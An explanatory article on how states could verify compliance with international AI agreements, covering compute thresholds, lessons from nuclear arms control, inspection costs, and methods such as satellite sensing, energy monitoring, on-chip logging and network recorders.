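# How compliance with international AI agreements could be verified

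## What there would be to verify, and why states now ask

Verifying an international agreement means checking whether the parties are keeping it, chiefly by detecting violations. Agreements on artificial intelligence would limit how states and their companies develop the most capable AI models, or require them to report what they are developing. Such limits are only proposals so far, but researchers are already working out how to check them, because a state that holds back while a rival secretly carries on may end up worse off than it would with no agreement. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that states may be much more willing to accept rules that they can reliably verify.

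Opinions differ on whether anyone could verify such rules well enough. Mauricio Baker concluded in a 2023 report that, based on the record of nuclear arms control, the problem looks manageable with preparation. Wasil and colleagues rely on a combination of ten imperfect methods. Sceptics expect the violations that matter most to escape any checks states would accept.

Verification, in the narrow sense, means finding out whether the parties to an agreement are complying with it. It is separate from the rules and their enforcement, just as a radar gun is separate from a speed limit and a fine. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) similarly divides AI agreements into the rules that the parties commit to, the institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and the technical mechanisms that put them into practice. The paper counts both inspections and export controls as mechanisms,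 but only inspections are verification in the narrow sense, because export controls prevent actions rather than detect them. Verification can succeed completely and the agreement still fail, if the other parties learn of a violation and do nothing. Verification also can't make up for a badly written rule, such as a promise to build only "safe" AI, which gives an inspector nothing to measure.

### How good the checking has to be

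A verifier can miss a real violation or raise an alarm over an innocent activity. If it misses a violation, the violator gains a lead that the other states have given up. False alarms do their damage more slowly. Each one calls for a follow-up, perhaps a visit by foreign inspectors to a site full of commercial or military secrets, and a state that is falsely accused again and again has a good reason to leave the agreement.

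False alarms are also far more numerous than intuition suggests, because violations are rare. Suppose a country has 50,000 buildings large enough to hide a forbidden data centre, and one of them does. A remote observation method has a 90% chance of flagging that building and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. It will then flag about 500 buildings by mistake, and any given flagged building has roughly one chance in 550 of being the right one. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any search for something rare. Tightening the test so that it flags fewer buildings reduces false alarms but raises the chance of a miss, and only better information can reduce both.

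Paul Nitze, a senior American negotiator, gave the best-known statement of arms controllers' standard for verification in 1988, when the US Senate was considering the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. He considered verification effective if it reveals a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. Arms controllers have never asked for perfect detection. Wasil and colleagues apply Nitze's idea to AI. They want warning signs that are "early and reliable", meaning that the signs come before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage and that a violation would very probably be detected. They point to discussions of such warning signs in a 1946 American report on atomic energy.

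The standard requires that detecting a violation and responding to it take less time in total than the violator needs to profit from it. This excludes small violations, since they bring little profit. It also makes the quality of verification depend on things outside the verifier's control, such as how fast governments decide. For AI, the difficulty lies in the time a violator needs to profit. A missile force takes years to build and stays visible afterwards, whereas a training run (the computation that produces or improves an AI model) leaves behind a file that its owner can copy and move. Discovering the run after it has ended may be too late, so most detection has to happen while the violator is gathering the equipment or during the run.

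### Why most proposals watch compute

Developers build AI models from algorithms, data and compute, which can mean either the computing work that training requires or the capacity to perform it. Algorithms and data are information that fits on a disk, crosses borders unseen and can be copied at almost no cost, so a verifier has little hope of counting them. Compute, however, comes from AI chips, specialised processors that developers use in large numbers. These chips are made in factories, take up space, draw electricity and give off heat.

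The usual unit for the computing work in a training run is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single step of arithmetic. The total for a run is the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, times the duration. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip often used as a standard for comparing computing capacity, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a reasonable guess is that developers achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s complete 10^25 FLOP in about a month. Wasil and colleagues give about 10^25 FLOP as the size of the largest training runs in 2024. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s correspond to a facility of about 10 megawatts, which is the electricity demand of several thousand homes.

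A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy the same facility for more than nine months, or a facility ten times as large for about one month. A violator can therefore use a smaller facility by accepting a longer run, but only within limits, since the run would take about eight years with 1,000 such chips. Newer chips shorten all these times but don't change the trade-off. Compute is attractive to a verifier because anyone who wants to finish a large run soon has to assemble a large number of chips.

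The chip supply also makes verification easier because it depends on very few companies. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the advanced packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A verifier with access to a handful of companies could in principle count each new chip where it is made.

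Even without an agreement or special access, outsiders can trace most frontier AI chips to their owners, but they can locate far fewer. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry from public sources. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide to the companies that own them. Its catalogue of data centres accounts for just 15% of the total, although that project looked only for large and visible sites. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

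Compute has a drawback as a target because it measures an input, while the worry is about what the resulting model can do. People disagree about whether compute will remain a good guide to a model's capabilities as algorithms improve.

### Two sample rules and two ways to break them

Most proposals that rely on compute include a compute threshold, a level above which an agreement's rules apply. Koopmanschap and Barten note that drafters can state the threshold as a total, in FLOP, or as a processing speed, in FLOP per second. A total describes a training run, while a speed describes a facility, so a verifier can use a speed threshold to identify which buildings are large enough for the rules to apply.

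Two simple rules show what a verifier would face. A *declaration rule* requires each state to report every training run on its territory that uses more than, say, 10^25 FLOP, giving the place, dates, chips and total compute. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to notify the European Commission at the same threshold. A *cap* prohibits any training run of more than, say, 10^26 FLOP.

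The declaration rule only requires reporting, so a state that complies gives up some secrecy but no capability, and the temptation to cheat is modest. The verifier has to establish that the reports are accurate and that none is missing, and the second is harder. A cap requires a real sacrifice because it restricts the developer with the most to gain from a larger run. That developer cannot report such a run without admitting a violation, so it has to hide the run or describe it as something else. A cap also has to be drafted carefully. For example, the parties need to agree beforehand whether a developer that trains a model up to the limit, stops, and resumes a month later from the saved file has carried out one run or two.

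Both rules depend on a further requirement that states declare the sites where large runs could take place. Without this list, a verifier would not know where to look or what was missing. Once the list exists, a state can cheat in two basic ways, which closely match the two that Wasil and colleagues set out to detect.

One violation is the undeclared data centre, a large computing facility that the state builds or keeps but leaves off the list. The verifier is looking for a physical site, with a building, a power supply, a cooling system and chips that somebody sold it. Finding it is most of the proof, because a large secret facility is a violation whatever its chips are doing.

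The other case is a forbidden training run inside a declared data centre. The building, the chips and the electricity bill are all known and legitimate, and a satellite picture of the site looks the same whether or not its operator is cheating. The verifier has to learn what the chips are computing. They might be running an already trained model for millions of paying customers (inference), doing many small training runs that the agreement allows, or doing one large run that it forbids. Telling these apart requires some access to the machines or their records, which hold the things that companies and governments most want to protect. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity.

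Koopmanschap and Barten add a task that connects the two, which is to follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. If that works, undeclared data centres cannot get new chips, and the search for hidden capacity only has to cover chips made before the agreement began. Millions of chips already exist, so a state that expected an agreement would have some reason to stockpile them beforehand.

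### Where diplomacy stands

Much of the public demand for such tools has come from inside the industry. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists among the signatories Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta; and Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (Le360) adds that employees of Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the French company Mistral AI also signed. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, by which they mean AI systems taking over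 the work of building their successors.

The signatories argue that no single company or country can slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They did not ask for a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to want the option of slowing down later. The experts whom Nolan consulted said the companies want neutral, government-backed arrangements that can confirm that a slowdown is real and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company helped word the statement, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Its involvement makes the statement closer to company policy than a staff petition usually is. The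 statement is a request to one government and does not specify how the tools should be designed.

Meanwhile, US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to the Chinese commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and a continuing dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House did not define an incident. Such a channel could calm a crisis or help clear up a false alarm, but neither side can use it to find out what the other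 chooses not to disclose.

President Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he announced that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Neither report mentions a separate session of the dialogue, and it is unclear whether the round planned for November took place.

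Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The promise would be unusually hard to check. Outsiders can count chips, but they have no comparable way to tell whether an officer weighed a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

None of these arrangements, as the two governments have described them, provides for verification. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, does not provide for it either. Its parties report periodically on how they have carried it out, but they need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it sets no limit on compute that an inspector could check.

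The American government has also been wary of going further. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

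## The case from nuclear arms control

States have been checking each other's compliance with nuclear agreements for more than fifty years, and many people who think about AI agreements look to that experience for guidance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that do so. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker focuses on verification and is optimistic about AI, on two conditions.

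### Three nuclear systems

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not making them. Almost all of these countries have renounced the weapons under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency concentrates on uranium and plutonium, because getting enough of either in weapon-usable form is the hardest step in building a bomb. Each country reports how much it has and where. Inspectors then visit the declared sites and compare the material with the records by counting containers, weighing them, measuring radiation and sending samples to laboratories. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

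Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency usually visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting the loss of enough to make one bomb. It sets that amount at 8 kilograms for plutonium, though critics say 4 kilograms, or even 1, might be enough.

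These measures do not reveal sites that a state has kept secret. The IAEA's standard comprehensive safeguards agreements give inspectors little power to look for them. A supplement, the Additional Protocol, lets inspectors visit almost any location, generally with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for stray nuclear particles, but they still have to know where to go. Baker counts four countries in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran it acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had exceptional powers after the Gulf War.

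The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) checked each other's missiles without the IAEA. Their first agreements, in 1972, relied entirely on national technical means, a state's own ways of watching another without its permission, such as satellites. The Soviets had refused inspections because they feared spying, but accepted them in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty), and later for long-range weapons in START I and New START. Each side told the other where it kept its missiles and bombers, and could make a fixed number of inspections a year, between 10 and 28, to check these lists. A detailed list is easier to disprove than a total. If Russia had reported only a national total, the Americans would have needed to know about most of its bases to refute it. With a list, they could expose a false count by visiting a single base.

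Foreign monitors lived near a few missile plants and checked whatever came out. *If you can't trust then verify* describes American inspectors who spent two decades outside a Russian factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked the output of a plant in Utah. The INF Treaty also banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons.

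Bans on nuclear tests need few site visits, because an explosion sends waves through the ground, the sea and the air. The International Monitoring System, a network of about 300 sensor stations, records those waves and collects radioactive particles. Australia hosts 21 of its facilities, according to the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026). States built the network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, and it operates even though the treaty has never entered into force.

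The nuclear policy specialists Ankit Panda and James McKeon observe in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) that writers on AI often fail to distinguish the IAEA's work from arms control between states. The IAEA inspects a country's civilian nuclear industry to confirm that it is not being used for weapons, while the missile treaties let two rivals monitor each other's forces. To verify a cap on AI training runs, inspectors would have to look inside private companies, as the IAEA does, but in the most powerful countries, where the incentives resemble those under the missile treaties.

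### What inspectors caught and missed

The older safeguards failed repeatedly. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under comprehensive safeguards agreements, and the IAEA did not detect them. Iraq came close to producing a weapon, and did some of the work in buildings next to those the inspectors were visiting. The outside world learned how far the programme had gone only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991.

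Experts whom Baker cites attribute the gap to what the safeguards' negotiators believed around 1970. The negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants. They also thought that most states could not build a complete secret production line, and that no government would let inspectors roam. After Iraq, the IAEA quickly began to use powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples. But wider access required each state's consent, so the Additional Protocols spread slowly, and many countries had still not adopted one when Baker wrote.

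The strongest version of each system has a much better record. Baker found no known major failure in safeguards with an Additional Protocol, in the three missile treaties with inspections, or in the test-ban monitoring network, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. More broadly, seven states have pursued nuclear weapons while party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and none acquired them while still a party, though North Korea did after announcing its withdrawal.

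This record rests on very few attempts to cheat. Only Iran appears to have pursued a weapons programme while applying an Additional Protocol, and Iran denies that it did. Inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three Iranian sites, but it is unclear how long after the activity that left them. If there has been only one attempt, a system that misses half of all violations has an even chance of a perfect record. The six North Korean nuclear tests are better evidence, because a network that detects only 60% of such tests would have about a one in twenty chance of detecting all six. But North Korea announced its tests, so they are weaker evidence that the network would detect a small explosion that a state tried to hide.

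The missile treaties with inspections also led to just one allegation of a serious secret violation. The United States accused Russia of developing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, about five years after the work began. That was probably soon enough, because five years after the accusation Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles. Detecting a forbidden training run five years after it began would be too late.

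A programme that nobody discovered would not appear in the record. Baker thinks there have been few such programmes, because a state gains prestige and deterrence by revealing its weapons and because new leaders often disclose what their predecessors hid. Of the ten states that acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce them. This reasoning applies poorly to AI, because a government could benefit from using a forbidden model in research or cyber operations without revealing that it exists.

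Judging by the strongest systems also leaves out most of the failures, because states built those systems after weaker ones had failed or proved too limited. The first verification system for AI would have no predecessor to learn from and might perform more like the IAEA did before 1991.

### From nuclear weapons to AI chips

Baker's argument from nuclear arms control to AI covers only training that uses thousands of specialised chips. He assumes that states would require on-chip mechanisms, which are features built into an AI chip that record, report or limit what it does. One example is an activity log that nobody can alter without leaving traces. Inspectors would confirm that the chips are where their owners say and that the mechanisms are intact, then use the mechanisms to check what the chips had done.

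He next reviews the objections that states raised in nuclear negotiations and identifies those most likely to recur: secrecy and security, direct costs, and the lack of legal authority and precedent. He counts a difficulty as manageable if states adopted a nuclear system that faced one at least as great, and that system worked.

Nuclear arms control offers strong precedents for verifying compliance while protecting secrets. Nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the Americans and Soviets disclosed their nuclear weapon bases, which are surely as sensitive as data centres. They also let inspectors stand close to secret equipment. Under New START, the host opened the front of a missile but draped a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. An AI equivalent would check a chip's activity without exposing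 the model or its data. Baker's first condition is to develop checks that are private, secure and affordable, and in 2023 nobody had a finished method.

His second condition is to build a limited system early and make it easy to expand. The IAEA began with research reactors, extended its inspections to all declared nuclear facilities, and started to look for undeclared ones only in the 1990s. The Americans and Soviets allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. The IAEA could adopt new inspection technology by majority vote, but broader access had to wait for countries to ratify it. An AI agreement would avoid some of that delay if it let its inspectors update their methods without a new treaty.

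The precedents for this argument come from different agreements. Rival powers revealed military secrets to each other under the missile treaties, and many countries opened a private industry to inspection under the IAEA. But no nuclear agreement obliged the leading powers to open their most valuable private industry to a rival's scrutiny. The closest precedent is that states with nuclear weapons voluntarily offered their commercial nuclear plants for IAEA inspection, to calm other countries' fears of a competitive disadvantage.

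### What the inspections would cost

Baker compares inspecting AI chips with the IAEA inspections that states already accept, to see whether the cost would be tolerable. The results depend on rough guesses, which he deliberately set so that any error would tend to overstate the cost for AI.

| | IAEA inspections | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of visits | 2,900 inspections a year | 100–1,000 large data centres worldwide |
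| Items examined a year | about 165,000 | 58,000–580,000 |
| Output lost to interruptions, as a share of world product | 0.002% | 0.006% |

The IAEA's 165,000 items consist of 25,000 seals and an estimated 140,000 other objects (250 at each of 560 facilities). For AI, inspectors would draw chips at random from a register and ask to see them. Suppose that M chips out of N are missing or altered. One draw then fails to find a bad chip with probability 1 − M/N, and n draws all fail with probability (1 − M/N)^n. For a 90% chance of finding at least one, that probability has to fall to 10%, which gives

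n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − M/N) ≈ 2.3 × N/M.

Baker assumes that there are 2.5 billion chips, far more than existed in 2023, and that a violation uses between 10,000 and 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would have to examine 580,000 chips if the violation used 10,000, and 58,000 if it used 100,000. Their workload would be at most about three and a half times the IAEA's.

To estimate the loss from interruptions, Baker starts with nuclear energy sales, about 0.4% of world product, and assumes that inspections halt each facility for two days a year. The loss is then 0.002% of world product. For AI, if a violation involves 10,000 chips, inspectors sample 0.023% of all chips, however many there are. If each examination idles 100 chips for a day, the loss is 0.006% of the chips' annual output. Baker counts this as 0.006% of world product by treating AI chips as if they produced all of it, which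 greatly overstates the loss.

Sampling looks easier with current numbers. Epoch AI counts about 20 million frontier AI chips, of which inspectors would need to examine only about 4,700 a year to catch a violation involving 10,000. But this assumes, as Baker does, that the violation lasts a year. At the speeds given earlier, 10,000 H100s need only a month for a run of 10^25 FLOP, so inspectors would have to repeat the sampling monthly and examine about 56,000 chips a year. That is still a third of the IAEA's workload. However, if better algorithms let a violator use only 1,000 chips, the number of chips to inspect each year would rise tenfold.

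The larger gap in the estimate is that inspectors can only sample chips on the register, so it leaves out the cost of finding undeclared data centres. It also leaves out the cost of designing and making chips with the required mechanisms, which Baker hopes research can keep low. He assumes, too, that inspectors can monitor chip factories without interrupting production. Within these limits, the calculation makes it fairly plausible that routine inspection of declared chips would be affordable.

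### How far the comparison holds

Baker concedes that states would probably not accept verification costs as high for AI as for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a lower priority. Nuclear negotiators had seen Hiroshima and the Cuban Missile Crisis, while some of the dangers of AI were still speculative. Baker expects the difference to shrink as the risks of AI become more pressing. The public statements by AI company staff in 2026 support this expectation, but Washington's reluctance to add guardrails does not.

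He also acknowledges that nuclear inspectors never had to establish what a computer had been doing. Enriching uranium leaves distinctive particles that inspectors can pick up with a cloth, but a training run leaves no obvious equivalent. Fujimoto and Benz similarly argue that nuclear verification uses physical measurements that trained experts can confirm against objective standards, while no comparable test exists for whether an AI system will cause harm. Their objection is strongest against rules about a model's behaviour. It has little force against counting chips, which are physical objects, as missiles are, and come from a far more concentrated supply chain than uranium does. Detecting a forbidden training run inside a declared data centre falls between these two cases and is the hard problem.

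A commentary from Uppsala University (2026) concludes that inspection regimes like those of the past will not be enough for AI. It recommends relying mainly on continuous monitoring and reserving on-site inspections for anomalies. The IAEA's cameras and the test-ban treaty's sensors are precedents for continuous monitoring, but the missile treaties are not, because they provided for only a few visits a year.

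### The nuclear record since 2023

New START expired in February 2026, leaving no nuclear arms control treaty in effect between the United States and Russia, according to DeCamp (2026) in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*. Its inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia later suspended its participation during the invasion of Ukraine. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes reports, around the time of the expiry, of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia had offered to keep the main limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, and by August no dialogue was under way, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). At Shenzhen in November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed on the need to reduce nuclear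 risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), but that agreement does not by itself restore inspections.

In Iran, the IAEA lost access as relations broke down. Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran then suspended cooperation. By that November, inspectors still had not been able to check about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. American and Israeli efforts to destroy the facilities and to force Iran to give up its programme in negotiations have not succeeded so far, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

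These events leave Baker's claim about detection largely intact, because none of them involved inspectors missing a violation they were looking for. They do weaken the assumption that states will accept again what they accepted before. The two countries that supplied his best precedents for intrusive inspection no longer inspect each other. China, the other leading AI power, has never joined a treaty that both limits its nuclear arsenal and lets foreign inspectors count it. If an AI agreement relied mainly on visits, states could stop allowing them in the same way. Satellites keep working when relations worsen, and the test-ban treaty's monitoring network has run for years even though the treaty is not in force.

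Panda and McKeon likewise consider domestic and international politics, more than technology, the main historical obstacle to strong verification. They warn against worst-case thinking, which governments tend to fall into when they are uncertain about a rival's capabilities. On that view, even incomplete checks are worth having if they reduce the uncertainty. They also stress definitions, which caused disputes under the missile treaties. Russia, for example, argued that American drones counted as cruise missiles under the INF Treaty. An AI agreement could lead to similar disputes over when a resumed training run counts as a new one.

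They also advise assembling technical advisers and doing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and they propose an exchange among verification experts. This has a good precedent. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviets of exceeding the underground test limit set by a treaty that neither side had ratified. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and two years later both governments ratified the treaty.

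## The case for combining many methods

Baker's case relies mainly on inspections, which a state can suspend. Wasil and colleagues combine ten methods, and think a state could use half of them without its rival's permission. They accept that a determined violator could evade any one method, but expect that evading all ten at once would be much harder.

### The ten methods

| What it requires | Method | What verifiers examine | Main weakness |
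|---|---|---|---|
| No permission | Remote sensing | Buildings, cooling equipment and heat | Sites may be underground or disguised |
| | Whistleblowers | Reports from staff, contractors and neighbours | Insiders may be few, loyal or afraid |
| | Energy monitoring | Electricity flowing to a site | Other industries use similar amounts |
| | Customs data | Shipments of chips and components | Misses chips made at home |
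| | Financial intelligence | Large payments for hardware | Shell companies can hide the buyer |
| Access | Data centre inspections | Chips, serial numbers, activity logs | The host may delay visits or falsify logs |
| | Chip factory inspections | Machines, output, chip features | Needs rare expertise, exposes trade secrets |
| | AI developer inspections | Code, records, interviews with staff | Software is quick to change or hide |
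| Special hardware | Chip location tracking | Signals showing where each chip is | Existing chips lack it |
| | Chip-based reporting | Automatic alerts about forbidden uses | Existing chips lack it, and false alarms are likely |

The methods that need no permission mainly help to find undeclared data centres. They can show that someone has built a large site or is buying many chips, but they reveal almost nothing about the software. Energy monitoring only loosely fits this group. Wasil and colleagues include it because a state could obtain a rival's grid data by espionage, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten say it needs the electricity company's cooperation.

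Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a secret project when more people know about it. If each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it, a project known to 200 people has an 87% chance of exposure, and one known to 20 has an 18% chance. Paying informants may raise these odds. The US securities regulator gives them 10–30% of the resulting penalties, and three people who exposed the misuse of customers' cash at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. But a government that ordered a violation would punish informants rather than pay them, so rewards and protection would have to come from abroad.

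Inspectors can learn much more. In a data centre, they can compare serial numbers with the declared list and, if the chips keep logs, use those logs to check how the chips have been used. In a chip factory, they can count the lithography machines to work out the maximum output. Wasil and colleagues also suggest short-notice inspections when a violation is suspected, which the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows.

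Location tracking relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a puzzle that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. If the reply takes one thousandth of a second, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. But chip-based reporting has a discouraging precedent. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards that slowed down when they detected that their owners were mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and by the following year miners had found ways around the limit.

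### When overlap helps

Wasil and colleagues pair each method with others that make up for its weaknesses. Electricity use may reveal a data centre that satellites cannot see, and factory inspections cover the domestic chips that customs records miss. They compare the combined methods to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up, because a violation that gets past one method will usually be caught by another.

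The earlier example of a country with 50,000 large buildings, one of which hides a data centre, shows how much a second method can add. Suppose that satellite analysis has a 90% chance of flagging the right building and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Suppose also that electricity records do equally well, and that the two methods' errors are unrelated.

| Inspectors visit a building if | Chance of visiting the right one | Innocent buildings visited |
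|---|---|---|
| satellites flag it | 90% | about 500 |
| either method flags it | 99% | about 1,000 |
| both methods flag it | 81% | about 5 |

Requiring both methods to flag a violation cuts false alarms a hundredfold and raises the chance of a miss only from 10% to 19%. A verifier using one method would have to accept far more misses to get so few false alarms.

These gains disappear if the methods fail for the same reason. A data centre hidden in a large factory can escape both satellites and electricity records, because the factory explains the heat and the power use. Customs and payment records are both much less useful against a state that makes its own chips. A violator who extracts a chip's secret key may be able to fake both its location and its reports. The most general shared weakness is in detecting small sites, which give off less heat, use less power, employ fewer people and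 buy fewer chips. Wasil and colleagues give no detection rates for their methods. Their claim is plausible but will remain untested until someone runs the exercises they call for, in which one team tries to evade the system and another tries to catch it.

### What a large secret site would show

Suppose a state wants to break a cap by completing a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. At the speed assumed earlier, an H100 delivers 4×10^14 FLOP per second, and 90 days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the number of chips needed is

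10^26 / (4×10^14 × 7.8×10^6) ≈ 32,000.

With its share of the servers, networking and cooling, each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so the site needs about 45 megawatts.

A site this large is hard to disguise as an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that even a 10-megawatt data centre has rows of cooling towers or large chillers beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a test of software that searches satellite images for data centres. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below. This result is encouraging, but the sample was small and nobody had tried to hide the sites.

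Electricity records would show a steady load of 45 megawatts, day and night. Most commercial buildings use less at night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do not. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which use up to 500 megawatts. A verifier could therefore list suspicious loads but would need images, purchase records or a visit to identify a data centre.

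Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they consider a site at the top of that range difficult to hide. The example falls within this range.

### Checking what declared chips compute

Inside a declared data centre, the verifier has to check the operator's account of what the chips did. The most direct evidence would come from mechanisms on the chips themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that an H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and software can access them, so they offer little protection against a determined violator. A stronger design adds a separate processor that monitors everything entering and leaving the AI chip, in a casing that erases the processor's secret keys if anyone breaks in. According to Ansari, this design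 still needs research and has no working prototype. A foreign government would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the chip during manufacture.

Network recorders avoid relying on the AI chips. They are devices that copy the data passing through a data centre's cables. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system that works as follows:

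1. Recorders on the cables between servers capture the traffic and compute a hash of each piece, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. The verifier receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the data, which contain trade secrets and customers' messages.
3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data.
4. A guarded computer with no outside connection re-runs that work and discloses only an answer agreed in advance, such as whether the declared model produced the output.

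Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Guards and cameras would have to protect the equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a simpler arrangement that records only the traffic between the data centre and the outside world. It would need fewer recorders, but they would miss the data that chips exchange inside the data centre, which makes up most of the traffic in a training run.

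Recomputation means re-running a sample of the work on trusted machines. For training, Ansari describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in which the operator regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model. A verifier then repeats the training between two copies and checks that it turns the earlier one into the later one. For inference, checking takes less computing than the original work. A model writes its answer one piece at a time, but a verifier who already has the answer can process all the pieces at once, often three to five times faster, according to *DiFR* (2025). At that speed, rechecking 1% of a data centre's output would take 0.2–0.33% of the computing that produced the full output.

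Re-running a model rarely reproduces its results exactly, even when nobody has cheated, because different chips and software round numbers differently. The *DiFR* method therefore measures how far the results differ. It either reuses the random choices from the original run and compares the words produced, or compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations.

The formula for the number of chips to inspect also works for sampling a log. If 1% of the logged segments are false, 300 random checks catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If only 0.1% are false, 300 checks catch at least one with a probability of 26%, and the verifier needs about 3,000 checks to reach 95%.

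This works only if the log is complete, because an operator who leaves the forbidden run out of it will pass every check. The verifier therefore has to add up the logged work and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time, for example by measuring their electricity use. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, which describes a planned pilot, sets a target of at most 10% error in estimating computing work from power. In a declared data centre with 320,000 chips, 10% is 32,000 chips, enough for the whole forbidden run in the example. Random errors would partly cancel out over 90 days, but a constant bias would not. The operator could also claim that some chips were idle or running inefficiently.

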